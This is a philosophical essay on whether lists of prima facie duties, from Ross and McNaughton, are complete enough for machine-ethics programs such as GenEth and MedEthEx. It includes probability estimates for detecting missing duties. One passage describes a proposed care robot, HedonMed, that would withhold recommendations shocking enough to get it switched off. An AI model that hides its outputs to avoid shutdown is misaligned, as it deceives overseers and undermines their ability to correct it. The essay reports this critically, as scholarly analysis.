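A list may lack a duty. If it contains only harm and benefit, nothing on it explains why a patient may decline a little extra comfort. A list may also have the right duties but scales that are too coarse, so a little comfort and the end of debilitating symptoms both score 1. Or it may have every duty and sufficiently fine-grained scales, but no rule for weighing one duty against another.

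Ross deliberately left such a rule out of his theory. He compares judging an act to judging a poem. A poem may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and nobody deduces its overall beauty from its particular merits and defects.

A contradiction can reveal a missing duty or a coarse scale, although it doesn't show which. It can't reveal the lack of a weighing rule, since any rule would have to treat the two dilemmas alike. That gap shows up when people agree on all the scores and still don't know what to do, as they might with the parents' gutters and the stranded friend. (If a duty's weight can depend on facts other than its degree, as holists about reasons think, identical profiles may deserve opposite verdicts even when no duty is missing.)

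A weighing rule can also be partial. In *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, McNaughton (1996) finds two ideas in Ross's remarks about promises and beneficence. The first is only that the two duties are distinct. A promise still counts for something when breaking it would do slightly more good, so the extra good has to be large enough to outweigh it. The second idea ranks promises from trivial to solemn and good deeds from slight to great. Only a great good could then outweigh a fairly trivial promise, and no good could outweigh a very solemn one.

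McNaughton finds the ranking unattractive for promises but more plausible for serious harms, such as killing an innocent child. MedEthEx's rule gives a fully autonomous refusal the same absolute protection. Two people could accept the same list of duties but disagree about that rule, and adding a duty wouldn't settle their disagreement.

"Complete" can also describe a whole ethical theory. Anderson and Anderson call a theory complete if it can determine the correct answer to every dilemma, and they say ethicists generally see such a theory as a goal and don't expect to have one now. A list without a weighing rule can't be complete in that sense, however long it is. Some later pluralists offer more than a list. According to Hurka (2019), in *Garrett Cullity, Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*, Cullity identifies factors that contribute to moral verdicts, as Ross's duties do, and also describes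 how they contribute.

### What Ross claimed for his list

Finding a new duty would not refute Ross. He offers his division of duties "without claiming completeness or finality for it", and later calls the list "correct as far as it goes though not necessarily complete". He drew it up by reflecting on what people really think about their duties, and he would welcome a better classification if more reflection produced one.

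A few pages later, Ross is more confident. After tracing duties to the good that people can do, the wrongs they have done, the benefits they have accepted and the promises they have made, he writes that these seem to be, in principle, "all the ways in which prima facie duties arise". A contradiction would count against this remark only if the missing duty came from none of these sources and not from non-maleficence either.

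In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter that contains his list, Ross treats the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of science. The theorist must first compare these convictions and "eliminate any contradictions they may contain". He should reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. Ross's method can therefore lead the theorist to drop a verdict as well as to add a duty.

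Ross's original list has seven entries and the shortened version has five, while *Kantian Intuitionism as a Framework for the Justification of Moral Judgments* counts eight basic principles. Some of the difference comes from how the duties are divided. For example, *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant* lists not lying separately from keeping promises, whereas Ross derived much of the duty not to lie from an implicit promise.

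Audi's *The Good in the Right* (2004) connects Ross's duties to Kant's ethics. Ross thought the basic principles were self-evident and nobody could prove them. *Kantian Intuitionism* replies that a more comprehensive principle can still support a self-evident one. For a program like GenEth, the more comprehensive principle could provide a reason to accept or reject a proposed duty besides the word of the ethicist who proposed it.

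### Is interaction new to Ross?

A list of duties for a medication reminder doesn't have to cover all of ethics. In their 2009 essay, Anderson and Anderson say one advantage of prima facie duties is that biomedical ethics, business ethics, journalism, law and sport can each have a different set. In a later interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson says machines will probably work in particular domains for the foreseeable future, with a limited number of relevant features in each. She also thinks everything a machine does around people has some ethically relevant feature, so even a narrow list has to cover trivial actions.

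A contradiction between two medication cases shows that the list of duties for medication reminders is inadequate. Whether Ross's list is also inadequate depends on whether his duties already cover the new duty.

McNaughton explains how this can happen by distinguishing basic duties from derivative ones. Ross derives the duty to obey the law from three basic duties. Citizens owe their country gratitude for its benefits, they have implicitly promised to obey by living there, and its laws do good. If a government is bad enough, the last reason disappears and the duty to obey weakens. Sometimes all the reasons can disappear. When a parent plays the card game Cheat with their children, everybody has agreed to lie and nobody comes to harm, so the fact that something is a lie is no reason against saying it.

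Interaction looks like a derivative duty of this kind. Ross's duty of beneficence covers improving someone's virtue, intelligence or pleasure, so it includes both keeping a lonely patient company and getting help for one who may have collapsed. Fidelity may also apply, because Ross counts deliberately creating an expectation as an implicit promise. A care home that sends reminders and waits for answers arguably leads patients to expect that somebody will check on them if they don't reply.

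A case without those reasons would test this. Suppose the patient is visibly well, has his daughter with him, and has agreed with the home that nobody will follow up on missed reminders. If the ethicist sees no reason left to notify the overseer, the duty of interaction was missing from GenEth's list but already covered by Ross's. If the ethicist still thinks the patient's silence counts in favour of notifying, interaction may be a basic duty that Ross missed.

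Autonomy is a more plausible gap in Ross's list. If a patient declines a medicine that would make him a little more comfortable, the medicine might help him more than being overruled would annoy him. Beneficence then favours overruling him, and it isn't obvious that doing so injures him. A defender of Ross could say that the patient accepted care on the understanding that he could refuse it, so overruling him would breach the duty of fidelity. But many people would think it wrong to overrule him even without such an understanding, and none of Ross's duties clearly explains why.

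The eldercare robot's duty to maintain its readiness is more clearly derivative. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson says that the duty keeps the robot able to fulfil its other duties and doesn't imply that the robot has moral status. Listing it separately is still practical, because a robot can measure its battery more easily than it can work out how a flat battery would affect its patients. However, a list that mixes basic and derivative duties may count one consideration twice. For example, if a patient is silent and may have collapsed, that possibility could affect the scores for both harm and interaction.

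### An unconnected heap?

Critics have called Ross's list an unconnected heap of duties. They say that if nothing explains why some duties are on the list and others are not, people who disagree about it can only appeal to their conflicting intuitions.

McNaughton replies that a theory can be systematic with several basic principles, as Euclid's geometry is with five axioms, and that Ross does systematise ordinary morality by reducing many everyday duties to a few basic ones. People can therefore argue about what belongs on the list. They can try to shorten it by showing that one duty is a special case of another, as Ross did when he brought justice under the duty to produce good. To add a duty, they have to show that it doesn't derive from those already listed.

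The comparison with Euclid is only partly convincing. McNaughton calls Euclid's geometry systematic because its axioms work together and cover their subject, but Ross's list of duties may be incomplete, so we don't know whether it covers its own. Ross's duties also often conflict with one another, unlike Euclid's axioms.

McNaughton looks for a further connection between the basic duties without much success. Ross sorts some of them by whether they rest on one's own earlier acts or on other people's, but this grouping doesn't determine which duties belong in each group. For example, it doesn't explain why other people's past kindness creates a duty of gratitude while their past cruelty creates no duty of revenge. A Kantian test of each duty might connect them better, though McNaughton leaves open whether the duties would then still be distinct.

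In *Rossian Moral Pluralism*, Desaulniers examines two similar objections by the philosopher Brad Hooker (not the Hooker who wrote with Kim). Brad Hooker argues that pluralism lacks a justification because it rejects a founding principle, and that it often doesn't settle what to do. Desaulniers finds two existing replies insufficient and offers her own defence of Ross.

The objection that a list of duties is just a heap is more serious for GenEth than for Ross, because GenEth doesn't check whether a new duty follows from the others. Its designers could add McNaughton's check by having the ethicist first try to explain the new verdict with the existing duties. The Andersons say that users can remove redundant duties, but a contradiction doesn't show which duties are redundant. Finding those requires deleting a duty and seeing whether a principle still fits all the verdicts.

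### Could one duty be enough?

Unlike Ross, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argue in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that people have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare. To satisfice is to choose something good enough, even if it isn't the best available. They take welfare to be happiness. They also argue that machines have the same duties as people.

Lucas and Comstock call their imagined care robot HedonMed. It would respect a patient's autonomy because feeling in control makes people happier, but would overrule the patient on the rare occasions when welfare required it. When it lacked the time or information to work out an action's effects, it would use rules of thumb that look much like prima facie duties. Lucas and Comstock say their theory gives the same verdict as the Andersons' in the eldercare case.

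A one-duty theory can still face a contradiction, because two dilemmas may have the same difference in expected happiness but opposite verdicts. Its defender can correct an estimate of happiness or reject a verdict, but can't add a duty.

Correcting the estimate works well for the patient who declines and the patient who doesn't respond. Suppose the medicine adds 1 unit of happiness, and calling the overseer removes 2 units if the patient has said no but only 0.5 if he has said nothing. Suppose also that one silent patient in twenty has collapsed, and that prompt help would then add another 100 units. Notifying has an expected value of 1 − 2 = −1 for the patient who declines and 1 − 0.5 + 100/20 = 5.5 for the silent one. These values explain both of the ethicist's verdicts without a duty about interaction, although somebody still had to notice that silence mattered.

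Promises are harder to explain this way. Ross says he would keep a promise rather than help someone else if both did equal good. If the profile lists only good, both actions have the same score, yet one is preferable. Ross concludes that fidelity is missing from the profile. A utilitarian would say the scores are wrong, because breaking a promise also weakens people's trust in promises.

Ross gives this reply its due and then answers it. In his example of 1,000 units of good against 1,001, suppose that keeping the promise also produces x units by strengthening trust, and that breaking it costs y units by weakening trust. Keeping it is better overall if x + y is greater than 1. But now suppose that breaking it would directly produce 1,000 + x + y + z units. The total after the loss of trust is

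1,000 + x + y + z − y = 1,000 + x + z

which is z more than keeping the promise would produce. The utilitarian has to say that the promise should be broken, however small z is, and Ross doubts that anyone really thinks about promises like that. He also imagines two men dying alone together. If one breaks a promise to the other, it can't affect the general trust in promises, yet he still seems to have a duty to keep it.

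Satisficing avoids part of this objection, since keeping the promise may be good enough even if breaking it would do slightly more good. But if breaking it is also good enough, the theory permits either choice, whereas Ross thinks one should keep the promise. Similarly, if an ethicist gave opposite verdicts on two dilemmas, the verdicts would not contradict each other under a satisficing theory as long as both actions in each dilemma were good enough.

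A one-duty theorist can also say that the ethicist is wrong. In Lucas and Comstock's proposal, experts' judgments don't justify any of HedonMed's answers, and those answers may move away from expert opinion as HedonMed gains information. If a theory allows any expert verdict to be rejected, it needs some other test, such as measuring how happy patients are. Lucas and Comstock make testing harder by having HedonMed withhold any recommendation so shocking that people would switch it off. Its agreement with doctors would then be weak evidence for the theory.

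A contradiction doesn't show whether ethics has one basic duty or several. A pluralist may treat the missing consideration as a new duty, and a one-duty theorist may treat it as a fact that affects happiness, but the program needs to record it either way. Michael Anderson comes close to saying this in the 2021 interview. He thinks the set of ethically relevant features is probably finite and notes that utilitarians might count net good as the only one, but he argues that finer features may still help to show the reasoning behind a decision. A nurse can question a robot's assessment that a refusal was fully autonomous more easily than its assessment that net good was 3 instead of 2.

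Anderson gives no argument that the set is finite, and even a finite set could be too large to list. It also wouldn't be obvious when the list was complete.

### How likely are two profiles to coincide?

A list of duties may still be incomplete when new cases stop producing contradictions. A contradiction requires two dilemmas with the same profile, and such pairs become rare as the list grows.

Suppose each duty has five levels, from −2 to +2, and one action's degrees are always the negatives of the other's. The first action's degrees then determine the whole profile. Three duties give 5³ = 125 possible profiles, and seven duties, as many as the eldercare robot has, give 5⁷ = 78,125. Suppose also that someone enters fifty cases independently and that every profile is equally likely. Fifty cases form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so

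expected number of coinciding pairs = 1,225 / number of profiles

| Duties | Possible profiles | Coinciding pairs expected in 50 cases | Cases needed to expect one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 9.8 | 17 |
| 4 | 625 | 2.0 | 36 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.39 | 80 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.078 | 178 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 0.016 | 396 |

Two dilemmas with the same profile reveal a missing consideration only if their verdicts differ. If the list lacks a consideration that reverses the verdict in one dilemma out of ten, such a pair has opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Fifty cases would then produce an average of about 1.8 contradictions with three duties, but only 0.003 with seven. With seven duties, it would take more than 900 cases to expect one contradiction, even though the list gets a tenth of all verdicts wrong.

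Each new duty scored on five levels makes chance matches between dilemmas five times rarer, even if the duty is irrelevant and its scores are random. Contradictions can therefore disappear just because the list of duties has grown.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. Real dilemmas cluster, and if the fifty cases were spread evenly over only 100 of the 78,125 profiles, about 12 pairs would match. The table counts a profile and its reverse as different, but the order of the actions makes no difference to GenEth's principle. Counting reversed profiles as matches roughly doubles the expected numbers. The two actions also don't always have opposite scores. In the refused antibiotic case, for example, they scored +2 and −1 on autonomy. If the two actions' degrees vary independently, fifty cases give about 3.1 pairs with matching differentials when there are three duties and 0.001 when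 there are seven.

In MedEthEx's test, a contradiction between two cases was impossible, because each of the 18 profiles had only one correct answer.

Checking for violations of dominance is much more informative than waiting for identical profiles. Even with seven duties, about 69 of the 1,225 pairs contain one dilemma that is at least as favourable to the first action as the other on every duty. If the ethicist prefers the first action only in the less favourable dilemma, no GenEth principle can fit both verdicts. Deliberately searching for contradictions also helps. If several people try to think of a case that contradicts the existing ones and fail, that is better evidence than fifty random cases without a contradiction.

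### When should the list stop growing?

If every awkward verdict leads to a new feature, each case may eventually have a feature of its own. Suppose feature fᵢ is present only in the preferred action of case i. GenEth would infer a duty to maximise each feature, and this principle would fit all n cases:

Δf₁ ≥ 1 or Δf₂ ≥ 1 or … or Δfₙ ≥ 1

But a new dilemma would score 0 on every feature, so the principle would favour neither action. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that a model matches the cases used to build it but is little use for new ones.

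The medication example is closer to this limit than it looks, because it has four duties and four verdicts. All four duties are necessary, assuming that interaction is 0 in the first three cases. Removing harm, benefit or autonomy alone leaves one case in which the preferred action does better on no duty, and removing interaction makes two cases contradict each other. Fitting the four verdicts is therefore no evidence that the list is right, though this doesn't make the duties artificial, since harm, benefit and autonomy were already familiar from medical ethics.

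Correct verdicts on unseen cases are better evidence. The test should use full descriptions of situations, because ethicists who see only the listed features can't respond to a missing one. Someone who doesn't know the principle should score the cases. The number of cases also matters. Most ethicists agreed with GenEth on all 11 questions that weren't in its training, but even if those questions had been a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 24% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out an error rate above 5% would take 59 correct answers in a row.

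A duty also gains support if it explains verdicts in dilemmas other than the one that introduced it. Autonomy has this support because it matters in dilemmas about refused treatments, medication reminders and drivers. Interaction has less support. It reappears in the eldercare robot, but the Andersons also worked on that robot, which does a similar job.

A duty shouldn't always have to be reused to stay on the list, because some real duties rarely matter in a particular domain. A medication robot may seldom need to make amends for a wrong, but it could still be right for the robot to apologise after giving a patient the wrong pill. A designer who deletes every rarely used duty could arrive at the "hastily reached simplicity" that Ross warned against.

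Agreement among independent experts would help show that the feature isn't one ethicist's invention. If two dilemmas had ten plausible differences and three experts each picked one at random, all three would pick the same one only once in a hundred times. But experts who trained with the same textbook are not fully independent. Three bioethicists who have read Beauchamp and Childress may well say "autonomy" because they learned that word. Agreement would be more persuasive if a nurse, a patient and a philosopher from another tradition described the same difference in their own words.
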